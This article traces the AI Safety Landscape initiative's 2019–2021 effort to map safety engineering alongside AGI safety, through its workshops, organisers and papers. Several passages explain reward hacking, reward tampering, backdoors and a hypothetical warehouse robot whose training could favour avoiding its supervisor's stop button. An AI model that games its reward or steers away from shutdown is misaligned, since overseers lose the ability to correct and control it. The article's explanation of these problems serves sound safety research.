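# The AI Safety Landscape initiative and its attempt to join safety engineering with AGI safety

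## Two fields concerned with AI safety, up to early 2019

The AI Safety Landscape initiative was an attempt to agree on one overview of what is known about making AI systems safe. It began in August 2019 at a workshop in Macao. Its organisers came from universities in Europe and Hong Kong, a French public research body, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By February 2021 they were inviting people to join a Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS).

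The map had to cover two fields, safety engineering and AGI safety. Safety engineering is the practice of finding hazards in a system and reducing their risk to an accepted level. It developed around safety-critical systems such as flight controllers, whose failure can kill, injure or do serious damage. AGI safety is research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and on how to keep such systems and their precursors from causing large-scale harm. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in one field and was moving into the other, pointed out in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) that people in the two fields meant different things by "AI safety".

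### How safety engineers argue that a system is safe

To make the doors of a metro train safe, for example, an engineer first defines the system and its use, including which parts count (motors, locks, speed sensor, the driver's button), where the trains run, and who rides in them. The engineer then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as doors being open between stations. For each hazard, the engineer estimates the risk by combining how bad the harm would be with how often to expect it. A fall from a moving train will probably kill someone, so the tolerable rate is very low. The safety requirements are therefore that the doors must stay locked whenever the train is moving, and that the lock may fail no more than once in a set number of million hours.

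After that the engineer gathers evidence that the finished system meets the requirements. This includes design reviews, tests, failure records for the components and sometimes a mathematical proof about the software (formal verification). The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim ("passengers cannot fall from a moving train") rests on narrower claims about the lock, the sensor and the code, and each of those rests on a particular test report or proof. In the last step, certification, a regulator or independent assessor examines the argument and accepts it or sends it back.

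Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Suppose, for example, that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, so that the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). A common target in civil aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or λ = 10⁻⁹. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target requires failure-free testing until e^(−λt) = 0.05, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years. Engineers overcome this problem by knowing how the system works. One person writes the requirement, another writes code to satisfy it, and a reviewer can trace one to the other.

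Machine learning breaks that trace at several steps. Often nobody can write the full requirement. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of an instruction to drive from York to London. A human driver fills in everything the instruction leaves out, but in an autonomous vehicle those decisions pass to a machine that lacks the human's grasp of context. The behaviour is also learned from training data rather than written by a programmer, and the result is a large set of numbers in which no line corresponds to "stop for pedestrians". Formal verification helps only a little. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues extended a classical algorithm to prove properties of neural networks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) called this work a breakthrough, but the networks had only 300 units in eight layers, and practical image classifiers were already far larger.

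The environment also changes, and a network that does well on data like its training data may fail on other data. Tiny deliberate changes to an image can also make a network misclassify it badly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that control theory lets engineers build aircraft and cars with an extremely low, validated chance of failure, but that machine learning has no comparable guarantee. In their call for papers for AISafety 2019, the organisers of the Macao workshop described the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering as inadequate for such systems.

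### What AGI safety researchers worked on

Nobody had built an AGI, and surveys of AI researchers at the time gave median dates for its arrival between 2040 and 2061, so early AGI safety work was mostly argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a badly chosen goal will not correct itself as the system gets smarter. Another argument is that very different goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together, these arguments imply that a small mistake in the goal could become a large problem that is hard to fix afterwards.

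By 2018, as Everitt and colleagues describe, several groups had translated these "lofty" concerns into problems in ordinary machine learning. Most of them used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Alignment, or value specification, is the problem of making that reward represent what people want. A boat-racing agent at OpenAI went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of finishing the race because its reward function was subtly wrong. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In a worse version, the system tampers with the reward signal or with the data that trains it. Everitt and colleagues report that cross-checking reward data between several sources greatly reduces the incentive to tamper.

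Side effects are damage an agent does to things its reward does not cover. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, illustrates them with a routing system that picks the quickest path between two points and breaks a vase on the way. Researchers had proposed penalising an agent for its impact on the world, but how to measure that impact was still a major open question.

Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction, including shutdown. It may not do so by default, since it collects no reward when it is off. One remedy is to compensate the agent for the reward it loses when someone stops it, so that it is indifferent to being stopped. Another is to make it uncertain about its own reward, so that it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that stopping is better. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when people can check only a fraction of what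 it does, or cannot easily judge the result. Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on human comparisons of short video clips, and in related work an agent learned the Atari game Bowling from fifteen minutes of human feedback. For tasks too hard to judge from a clip, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested having two systems debate, each exposing flaws in the other's case.

### One controller, two analyses

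The developers of a hypothetical warehouse robot trained its driving controller in simulation, giving it one point for each delivery and subtracting 0.01 points for each second of travel. It scored higher than every hand-written controller. The simulated workers kept to marked walkways, but workers in the real warehouse leave them to cut across corners, and the robot takes blind corners at 3 metres per second.

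An assurance engineer would go back to the definition of use, and find that the simulation described a different warehouse. The hazard is a person inside the robot's stopping distance. The harm is serious and the exposure frequent, perhaps dozens of crossings a shift, so the risk is too high to accept. A requirement follows: the robot must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. With speed v, reaction time τ, braking deceleration a and visible distance d, that is

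vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

If τ is 0.2 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and d at the corner is 1 metre, the highest permissible speed is about 1.6 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, the robot needs 2.85 metres to stop. The simulation score is no evidence about any of this. The engineer would probably leave the learned controller unchanged and add a separate speed limiter in conventional code, simple enough to verify. The safety case would then rest on the limiter, the brakes and the range sensor, so the controller could make mistakes at corners without anyone getting hurt.

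To an AGI safety researcher, the controller did exactly what it was rewarded for. Slowing for the corner loses perhaps one second, or 0.01 points, and the reward contains no term for people, so training favours speed, with injury as a side effect. A penalty for collisions would never have applied at corners during training, because the simulated workers never stepped round one. Penalising emergency stops might be worse, since a controller could reduce them by keeping to aisles where the sensor works poorly, which is reward hacking. The supervisor's stop button raises the question of corrigibility, because each press interrupts a delivery and loses points, so further training could favour routes that avoid the supervisor. The researcher would want to learn the reward from workers' judgements of the robot's driving, and to change the training so that interruptions do not lower the robot's score.

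The engineer's answer is better for this robot, because the limiter is cheap and works whatever the reward is. But it requires someone to write the safe limit as an equation, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose system. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues tried the nearest substitute, training a network on human-labelled examples to recognise and block catastrophic actions. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings but only a significant fraction in more complex ones. Such a limiter is itself a learned component, so the engineer again has difficulty producing evidence that it is safe.

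### Three earlier maps

The initiative's own slides, *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), list three earlier maps of AI safety as related initiatives.

The oldest is the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah, later one of the initiative's organisers, wrote as input for a conference. It has five branches: foundations (decision theory and the theory of rational agents), verification (does the system meet its specification?), validation (is it the right specification?), security and control. The headings run up to six levels deep. A safety engineer would know most of these names but might not recognise the contents. Value alignment, reward hacking and side effects come under validation, which takes up about half of the 41 pages, while testing and quality assurance gets less than a page.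 Corrigibility and scalable oversight are under control. No heading mentions hazard analysis, safety cases or certification. Mallah wrote for AI researchers looking for problems to work on. The institute also put the map online as the *AI Safety Research Landscape*, an interactive diagram with definitions and explained links between topics.

York's map was meant for a different reader, the developer who has to get an autonomous system approved. It came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023 on £12 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge* follows the order of an engineer's work. Part 1 covers hazards and the operating environment, part 2 building and verifying the system, part 3 deviations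 from required behaviour, and part 4 rules and regulations. Machine learning has its own entries in part 2, on whether the training data and the learning process are sufficient and how to verify the learned model. The entries gained practical guidance over time, much of it specific to a domain such as healthcare, driving or collaborative robots. None of the entries with guidance is about reward hacking or a system that resists shutdown. In early 2019 the work was still more a plan than a reference. An introduction dates from June 2018, and the document setting out the scope and structure dates from April 2019.

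DeepMind's map, which its safety researchers published in a 2018 blog post for general technical readers, is by far the smallest. It has three parts. Specification concerns whether the system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions, robustness concerns whether it stays within safe limits under unfamiliar conditions, and assurance concerns monitoring and controlling it in operation. The warehouse robot fits easily into this scheme. The reward that ignores people is a specification problem, the unfamiliar corner is a robustness problem, and the stop button belongs to assurance. Ward's post for York welcomed the scheme as a step towards applying safety engineering to more powerful AI, but noted that the categories overlap. DeepMind's narrow use of "assurance" may also confuse safety engineers, who use the word for all the work of justifying confidence in a system, including its specification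 and robustness.

### SafeAI 2019

The two fields met at SafeAI, a workshop held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the call for papers, the organisers wrote that "we must also bridge short-term with long-term issues". Their list of topics for submissions included safety standards and certification, runtime monitoring and experience from industry, as well as corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI.

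Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019) edited the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, which contain 22 papers. The bibliography dblp, in *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, lists them as one invited talk, twelve session papers and nine short posters. One session was on automated driving, and another was on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned systems. The session "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety" had two papers. The opening session was more mixed, with papers on robot motion planning, on negative side effects, and on making autonomous systems safe to interrupt, the last by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison.

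The speakers were equally varied. The keynote speakers were Sandeep Neema of the US defence research agency DARPA, on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, on ethically bounded AI, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which co-organised the day. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke on adversarial robustness, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London spoke on how to work out which states a neural agent can reach. In an invited talk, Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems to argue that an AGI should not have a utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. An IBM team won the best paper award for a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network through its training data.

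The programme included both kinds of work, though mostly in separate sessions. All five editors of the proceedings later helped organise the AI Safety Landscape initiative, which set out that August to map AI safety afresh.

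## The first two meetings and the plan for a shared map, August 2019 to February 2020

### Macao, August 2019

The initiative began as half of AISafety 2019, a two-day workshop held in Macao on 11 and 12 August alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The first day was for AI safety papers of any kind, with short talks followed by panels. The organisers reserved the second day for what they called the AI Safety Landscape. In the call for papers, they divided it into "Dimensions" and planned invited pitches on each one, along with structured panel discussions.

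Anyone could attend or submit a position paper of two to four pages on the Landscape. Submissions closed on 18 May, so the organisers had some division of the field in mind about three months before the meeting intended to agree on one. This was probably sensible, since people from such different fields might have made no progress if they had started from nothing.

Espinoza and colleagues wrote in their slides that they wanted the first meeting to produce preliminary agreement on the scope of AI safety, a simple set of top-level categories, and a plan for next steps. They accepted that one meeting was too short to go through each category in detail, but hoped the talks and panels would at least give a first view of the challenges in each, and of the gaps and pitfalls.

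John McDermid, a safety engineer who directed York's programme on assuring autonomy, spoke on the second day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* (2019). He gave the invited talk, which he wrote with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli and which appears in the proceedings, on a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. CSER, a centre for existential risk, helped sponsor the workshop.

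### The organisers

Eight people organised the Macao workshop. Six of them also organised SafeAI 2020, the New York workshop where they reported on the initiative: Huáscar Espinoza, Xiaowei Huang, Cynthia Chen, José Hernández-Orallo, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Richard Mallah. McDermid and Mauricio Castillo-Effen replaced the other two, Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Freddy Lecue of the aerospace and defence company Thales.

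McDermid and Castillo-Effen came from engineering. McDermid had made his career in the safety of computer-controlled systems, and Castillo-Effen worked at Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories. Espinoza was at CEA LIST, an institute of the French atomic energy commission, which also had an interest in safety-critical systems. François Terrier, from the same commission, gave an invited talk in New York on how to qualify such systems when they include AI components. Huang, at the University of Liverpool, worked on verifying neural networks, a subject that overlaps computer science and safety engineering.

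Three of the others had worked on more general AI and its long-term risks. Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, had written its map of the field. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, and Hernández-Orallo, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, led a project on the safety of different approaches to AGI. CSER described the result as a "systematic cartography of the risks of AGI" on its project page, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*. Hernández-Orallo's speciality was measuring what AI systems can do. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *José Hernández-Orallo*, he said he was interested in existential safety because new kinds of intelligence may be very different from ours. Chen, at the University of Hong Kong, was the eighth member of the group.

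The committee had a better mix of the two fields than most audiences at AI safety events. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that AI researchers and safety engineers both ran regular events called "AI Safety", but that attendance was so skewed that the events did not bring the two groups' thinking together. The committee could not change who came to a workshop, but people from both fields would decide what went on the map.

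### What the map was for

Espinoza and colleagues believed that people had only recently accepted AI safety as a "legitimate domain", and that it was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering. They first aimed to agree on terms. Safety engineers and AGI safety researchers often used different words for related things, and sometimes the same word for different things, so an engineer could read a paper on reward hacking without seeing how it related to hazards.

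McDermid and Jia gave some idea of what a translation would involve. They matched "avoiding negative side effects", a phrase from AI research, with avoiding hazards. They also compared "distributional shift", a change in the conditions a system meets after training, with what engineers of learned systems call robustness. The first match is rather loose. In the warehouse example, the side effect is the injury to a worker, whereas the hazard is the earlier state in which the worker is inside the robot's stopping distance. Engineers set requirements on that earlier state, so a map that treated the two terms as synonyms would lose an important distinction.

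The second aim was to concentrate on "generally accepted knowledge", by which the organisers meant knowledge applicable to most AI safety problems, even if some of it mattered more for certain applications or algorithms. This is a reasonable test for a reference work, whose readers want to know what practitioners agree on, but it suited safety engineering much better than AGI safety. Safety engineering had decades of established practice, and almost any safety engineer would accept that a project needs a hazard analysis. AGI safety had well-known problems and several proposed solutions, but no solution to corrigibility or scalable oversight that most researchers accepted. If the organisers had applied the test strictly, the AGI half of the map would have been filled with open questions, while the engineering half would have been filled with methods.

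The organisers partly allowed for this because they wanted to describe gaps and challenges as well as practices, and a gap can be generally accepted even when no remedy is. In their call for papers for the New York workshop, the SafeAI (2019) organisers described the goal as a "multi-faceted and integrated" view of current needs, challenges, and the state of the art and of practice.

The organisers planned to first produce a series of workshop reports. Each would summarise the discussion, and together they would outline the subfields that people working on AI safety should know. The organisers also wanted to coordinate with the groups behind the three earlier maps, and expected to work with them to "potentially evolve" the landscape into something more formal, such as a body of knowledge, which is an agreed and organised statement of what practitioners in a field should know. Software engineering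 and project management already had bodies of knowledge, and York was writing one for autonomous systems.

The initiative planned to work mainly through open, face-to-face meetings, held twice a year alongside AISafety and SafeAI. This kept costs low and brought in new people, but with six months between meetings and a different audience each time, the group could easily spend much of each meeting reopening old questions. This happened to some extent at the second meeting.

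### New York, 6 February 2020

The second meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices in New York on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI 2020. Participants discussed who would use the map and what form it should take. The plan had been a series of reports, but they now wanted something considerably more ambitious, an online, interactive knowledge base.

Espinoza and colleagues listed four groups of potential users: researchers at all levels, engineers in industry, regulators and policymakers, and others, including the media and laypeople. The tool would rearrange itself to suit the user's scenario and give each group its own entry point and "lens" on the contents. Participants suggested making it a guide built around questions, with particular attention to how terms in one field correspond to terms in another. They also saw it as a possible forerunner of technical standards. They had not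 decided whether it should be a wiki.

For the warehouse robot, an engineer might enter at "people in the robot's path" and find methods for calculating stopping distances and building a safety case. A link from there could lead to research on why the reward made the robot drive fast. A researcher could start at reward design and follow the same link in the other direction. A regulator would perhaps start with what evidence to demand before the robot enters service. Because all three would use the same entries, someone would have to write each one in terms they could all understand, and someone would have to decide which links were correct.

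A shared knowledge base takes far more work than a workshop report because it needs maintenance for as long as people rely on it. The participants recognised this. They discussed a working group, moderation and incentives for contributors, and they wanted to set boundaries, a timeline and intermediate deliverables. Their motto was "think big, start small". They also noted that they still had to determine what value the map would have for each group of users. Settling this first would have been easier, since an engineer looking for a verified method and a journalist looking for an explanation may not need the same tool.

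### Whether AGI belonged on the map

Participants at the same meeting asked whether to add AGI to the landscape. It was surprising to ask this so late, because the Macao call had already described a scope that ran from present-day systems "up to and including" AGI, and the call for SafeAI 2020 listed the safety of AGI systems among its topics. But putting AGI on a map of accepted knowledge suggests that practitioners ought to learn about it, which is a much stronger commitment than accepting workshop papers on the subject.

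The argument for including AGI in the map was that many AGI safety problems have analogues in present-day systems. Espinoza and colleagues cited value alignment and explainability, the ability to understand why a system behaves as it does, as examples. A robot whose reward leaves out people's safety has a small version of the alignment problem. If the small and large versions are the same problem, a map without AGI would leave out part of a subject that engineers already had to deal with.

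However, participants pointed out that AGI was still hypothetical. Some of its safety problems differ from those of existing systems and would not appear until someone built much more powerful ones. Those problems might therefore be less relevant to engineers and regulators in the near term.

The same problem can arise at both scales but need different solutions. The warehouse robot's speed limiter works without any change to the reward, but it has no equivalent for a general-purpose system. An engineer could therefore agree that the robot has an alignment problem and still have no use for alignment research, and an AGI safety researcher could accept that the limiter works without learning much about AGI. The case for inclusion is stronger where the methods carry over too. McDermid and Jia called AGI "a distant prospect", but they thought that one product of AGI safety research, the causal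 influence diagram, might connect the two communities. It shows how an agent's information, decisions and rewards affect one another, and they found it similar to the models that safety engineers use.

The objection about relevance is also limited, because it concerns only some of the intended users. Those users included researchers, many of whom worked on these problems. A tool with several entry points could have shown AGI topics to researchers but not to engineers. Even for regulators, "not yet relevant" is a doubtful reason to omit a topic, because standards take a long time to write. The organisers recorded the arguments on both sides but no decision.

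### Risk assessment and the social sciences

Participants also questioned whether the usual methods of safety engineering would work for AI at all. They wanted to reconsider how people validate, assure and approve systems with many "unknown unknowns". If a learned system can fail in ways that nobody listed in the hazard analysis, the estimate of total risk may be too low even if the estimate for each listed hazard is correct.

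Espinoza and colleagues suggested assessing risk from a different perspective, perhaps that of "machine behaviour", but they put a question mark after the phrase and did not develop it. It could mean studying a trained system by experiment, as a biologist studies an animal, and identifying hazards from what it does. This might reveal failures that no designer expected, but testing for rare failures would again be difficult.

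They were firmer about the social sciences, which they wrote "must play an important role" in the Landscape. They mentioned trust and economics, and thought that psychology could help with complex interactions. The social sciences are relevant even to a narrow engineering project. Whether a supervisor presses the robot's stop button in time depends partly on how much the supervisor trusts the robot, and no analysis of the controller will reveal that. Yet the organisers came mainly from computer science and engineering, and no social science body was among the main contributors they expected.

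### Objections to the categories

The Macao meeting had produced a first set of top-level categories, which the participants in New York criticised at some length. One of the categories was Foundations. Judging from their comments, the draft also covered runtime monitoring (checking a system while it operates), the development process, and ethics.

Someone proposed splitting Foundations into two parts, one for theory and one for context and risk assessment. This would have separated the two fields quite neatly, because an AGI safety researcher would expect to find the mathematics of rational agents under theory, while a safety engineer starts with context and risk assessment. A single heading kept the two fields together, but a reader from either field would have found half the section unfamiliar.

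Another comment was that policies and governance were missing, a serious omission for a map whose intended users included regulators. Participants also asked about design and implementation, and about interactions between machines. They wondered whether runtime monitoring should become part of a wider category on system architecture, meaning how the parts of a system fit together. The warehouse robot's limiter is an example of why it might. Putting a simple, verified component between the learned controller and the motors is an architectural decision, and monitoring speed is only part of what that component does. Participants also asked whether systems engineering practices belonged under process.

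The most far-reaching objection was to the top level. Participants thought it should either cover any related "trustworthiness" property or be split into more categories, perhaps with a separate one for ethics. Trustworthiness usually includes fairness, privacy and security as well as safety, so covering it would have meant mapping nearly everything that can go wrong with AI and made it harder to say where safety ends.

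Nearly all of these comments would have made the map larger. Participants also asked whether they could build on existing taxonomies or needed to start from scratch. They could draw on the three earlier maps and on *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a SafeAI 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. That paper classified features of AI systems instead of areas of research, under headings such as supervision, modification and motivation. It drew on cybernetics, machine learning and safety engineering, so it might have served as a neutral starting point. The organisers left the choice open and agreed to prepare a second version of the categories, listing what each one covered.

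### What the organisers promised

The chairs reported on all this the next day at SafeAI 2020. According to the programme on the SafeAI website, they were scheduled to speak for ten minutes, followed by a forty-minute session on papers relevant to the Landscape. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) told the audience that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". They also asked for restraint, because with so many perspectives in one room, someone could probably criticise any paper harshly for missing some important issue.

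The workshop received 45 submissions and accepted 13 full papers, two talks and 15 posters (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020, in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*). The programme favoured safety engineering over AGI safety. Assurance cases had their own session, while work on side effects, debate between AI systems and agents' incentives appeared mostly as posters, each with a two-minute pitch.

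Individuals at more than a dozen organisations had committed to work on the Landscape, and Espinoza and colleagues named three likely "pillar" contributors. One was the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHUAPL), a large American research laboratory that works mainly for the government. Another was DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable and explainable machine learning, with a strong interest in aerospace. The third was York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). All three had good reasons to want a map for engineers, but none was an AGI safety group. If they had written most of the entries, the contents would not have had the same balance as the organising committee.

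The commitments also came from individuals, which is weaker than having the organisations assign staff or money. The organisers seem to have known this could be a problem. They planned to release a specification document "in a couple of months" that would include basic rules of governance and a proposal for keeping the project going. It would also settle the concrete form of the Landscape and revise the categories.

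The next meeting was planned for IJCAI 2020 in Yokohama, Japan. The call for AISafety (2020) gave the dates as 11 and 12 July and again invited position papers on the Landscape. The proceedings appeared that July, but they gave the date as January 2021.

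## The papers and the consortium that followed, 2019 to 2021

Three papers appeared in workshop sessions on the Landscape, two in New York in February 2020 and one in the AISafety 2020 proceedings. They addressed smaller problems that anyone mapping the field would face, such as how a learned system fits into a safety case and what makes one AI system riskier than another, but did not try to map the whole field.

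### Putting machine learning inside a safety process

In Macao, McDermid, Jia and Habli had suggested giving an autonomous system a separate monitor to enforce a safety constraint, as the warehouse robot's speed limiter does. Such a monitor does not change the learned component, and a year later McDermid and Jia looked at how to make that component safer. Their paper was the only one in the Landscape session of the 2020 proceedings, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020).

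They proposed an "AI sandwich" with three layers. The top layer is the usual safety engineering process, from hazards and requirements to the safety case, with help from experts in the application. In the middle layer, machine learning specialists collect data, train the model and test it against those requirements. In the bottom layer, software engineers check the code for ordinary bugs. Requirements pass down from the top layer, and evidence comes back up. The top two layers form a loop, because developers retrain their models often and each new version may bring new hazards.

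McDermid and Jia tried this on a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. McDermid and Jia rebuilt the system. At each step, it chose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, for 25 possible actions. It could go from no vasopressor to the top level, 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, in a single step. Clinicians consider such sudden changes in dose dangerous because an increase can disturb the heart's rhythm and a decrease can make blood pressure collapse.

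The learned policy recommended a sudden major change in vasopressor dose for 35 per cent of patients, while the hospital records showed that clinicians had made one for 2.6 per cent. McDermid and Jia therefore defined such a change as the hazard and set the threshold at 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They then looked for causes in each layer. The engineers might have missed a safety constraint, the specialists might have trained the model carelessly, or the code might contain a bug.

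The main fault was in the middle layer. The system chose each dose from a description of the patient's current state that did not include how far the dose had moved since the previous step, so it had no reliable way to learn to avoid sudden jumps. McDermid and Jia added the change in dose to the description, and added a penalty for changes above the threshold to the function that training minimises. The share of patients with a sudden major change fell by 77.5 per cent, from about 35 per cent to 7.87 per cent, compared with about 2.6 per cent under the clinicians.

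This is a much better translation between the two fields than a list of matching terms. An AI researcher would call the fault a badly specified set of input features, and a safety engineer would call it a missing constraint. Both would agree on the repair, which the engineer could trace from the hazard to a particular term in the training objective.

But the result would not satisfy a certifier. The revised policy still made sudden changes three times as often as the clinicians did, and the requirement was only for a rate "closer to clinician policy", with no threshold for what was safe enough. The clinicians are also an awkward standard, since McDermid and Jia cite evidence that current practice with these drugs is suboptimal. The figures are for changes in dose, not deaths. The example also covers only one hazard, which the authors already knew about from medicine, and a full hazard analysis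 would have to find the others.

The warehouse robot can always stop, but a patient in septic shock has no equivalent safe state. A limiter like the robot's, which would block every large change, could therefore do harm, because withholding a large dose could be as harmful as giving one. McDermid and Jia expected that some kinds of machine learning would need a monitor because it is hard to build a constraint into their training, but they acknowledged that monitors are not always easy to define.

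The bottom layer was easier. They ran Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code without executing it, and required a report with no errors. A clean report helps rule out bugs that would undermine other evidence, but it gives almost no information about whether the doses are sensible.

### Failure rates that do not match

McDermid and Jia also identified two places where the layers do not yet fit together. The first is the safety integrity level, which many engineering standards use to rank a system by the risk it poses. A higher level requires stricter methods, such as more thorough testing or more backup components. For machine learning, researchers had listed several ways to achieve properties such as robustness, but nobody could rank them by how much risk they remove. McDermid and Jia thought either the two communities had much work left to do, or the concept did not readily apply to learned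 systems. The second is in newer standards such as UL 4600, for autonomous products, which set requirements around the learned component without making clear what evidence would show that a system meets them.

The other mismatch is in acceptable failure rates. A safety standard may allow one unsafe failure in 10 million hours of operation, while machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few per cent. If a car's pedestrian detector makes one judgement a second and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it makes 36 errors an hour, or 360 million in the period for which the standard allows one failure. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the next judgement comes a second later, but the two rates are still very far apart.

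McDermid and Jia pointed out that the standard's target applies to the whole system, so engineers can close some of the gap with redundant and diverse components. If every error counted and the detectors failed independently, the car would need six detectors to reach the target. Real detectors that learn from similar images will probably fail on some of the same pedestrians, so even six might not be enough. McDermid and Jia accepted that more work was needed here.

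### Capability, generality and control

The AI side of the initiative started from the complaint that discussions of AGI often treat intelligence as a single level and assume that risk rises with it. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a position paper presented in the Landscape session at SafeAI 2020, proposed measuring capability, generality and control separately.

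Their main tool, taken from psychometrics, the science of testing people's abilities, is a curve that shows how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each difficulty. They define capability as the area under this curve. For one simple learning agent, the average success rate was 0.28 and the capability was 3.32. If a tester doubled the number of tasks by adding ones far too hard for this agent, the average would fall to 0.14, but the capability would still be 3.32. The average depends on which tasks the tester includes, so it is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

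Generality is how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get harder. Suppose two agents both have a capability of 3.32. The first succeeds at every task up to difficulty 3.32 and fails at everything harder. The second's success rate declines in a straight line, from 100 per cent at difficulty 0 to zero at 6.64. At difficulty 2, the first agent always succeeds and the second succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. At difficulty 5, the first always fails and the second succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. By this definition the first agent is more general, because it never fails at easy tasks.

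A safety engineer would probably prefer the steep agent too. Its operators could restrict it to tasks below difficulty 3 and rely on it there, whereas no limit makes the gradual agent fully reliable. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggested using the measures in this way, to define a "safe area" for a system. This is close to an engineer's definition of use, although difficulty is harder to measure than a car's speed or the weather. They also conceded that their definition of generality does not capture what many people mean by the word, which is competence at very different kinds of task.

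To define control, they used a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some cells are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there until the episode ends. The difficulty of a layout is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. The agent's control in a layout is

control = H_max − H,

where H is the entropy of the cells the agent is expected to visit, a measure of how unpredictable its movements are, and H_max is the largest value H can take. On a grid of 16 cells, H_max is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. An agent that divides its visits evenly among four cells has an entropy of 2 bits and therefore a control of 2. One that wanders evenly over the whole grid has a control of 0. The overall score is the average over layouts where the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ, with δ a small number that the tester chooses.

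Burden and Hernández-Orallo claimed that more control means less risk, where risk is the chance of falling into a pit. They reasoned that, with H_max fixed, higher control means lower entropy, so the agent is less likely to leave a successful path and step into a pit. They did not test this experimentally, and the argument has a gap. An agent in a pit cannot reach the goal, so in any layout that counts towards the control score, the risk is already at most δ. If δ is 0.05, more control can only lower a risk that is already 5 per cent or less.

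Most of the danger may therefore lie in layouts that the score leaves out. An agent that goes straight to the goal in half of all layouts and straight into a pit in the other half has high control and a 50 per cent risk. A more erratic agent that always avoids the pits would have less control and no risk. The claim could still hold for agents that are otherwise similar, but control alone would be a bad safety measure.

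They were more careful about the other two factors, capability and generality. They thought greater capability usually brings more risk, because people cannot fully predict how an agent more capable than themselves will carry out a task. Yet a very incompetent system is also dangerous, since it fails at its job. Generality makes safety guarantees more laborious because there are more tasks to check, but it also makes a system's performance on easy tasks more predictable. Even control can be excessive, if an agent controls its surroundings so tightly that others lose their freedom to act.

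They asked other researchers for theoretical and experimental results, and continued the work themselves. Burden joined the project on generality and risk at CSER in July 2020. At SafeAI 2021, he, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a poster on experiments with side effects in SafeLife, a test environment that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had introduced at the previous year's workshop.

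### Work on the edges of the map

In the other paper in the New York session, Vahid Behzadan and Ibrahim Baggili proposed founding a field of AI forensics, as Bang and colleagues reported. Forensics is the investigation of evidence after something has gone wrong. If the warehouse robot injured someone, investigators would want to know whether the sensor, the limiter or the learned controller was at fault. Forensics is a useful addition to the map, whose other topics are mostly about preventing failures.

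In the summer of 2020, Hernández-Orallo introduced the Landscape to an engineering audience with a two-page paper in the workshop volume of a conference on dependable systems and networks in Valencia. *AI Safety Landscape* (2020) is subtitled "From short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence", so at least one organiser was still presenting AGI as part of the Landscape a few months after the New York meeting had left that question open.

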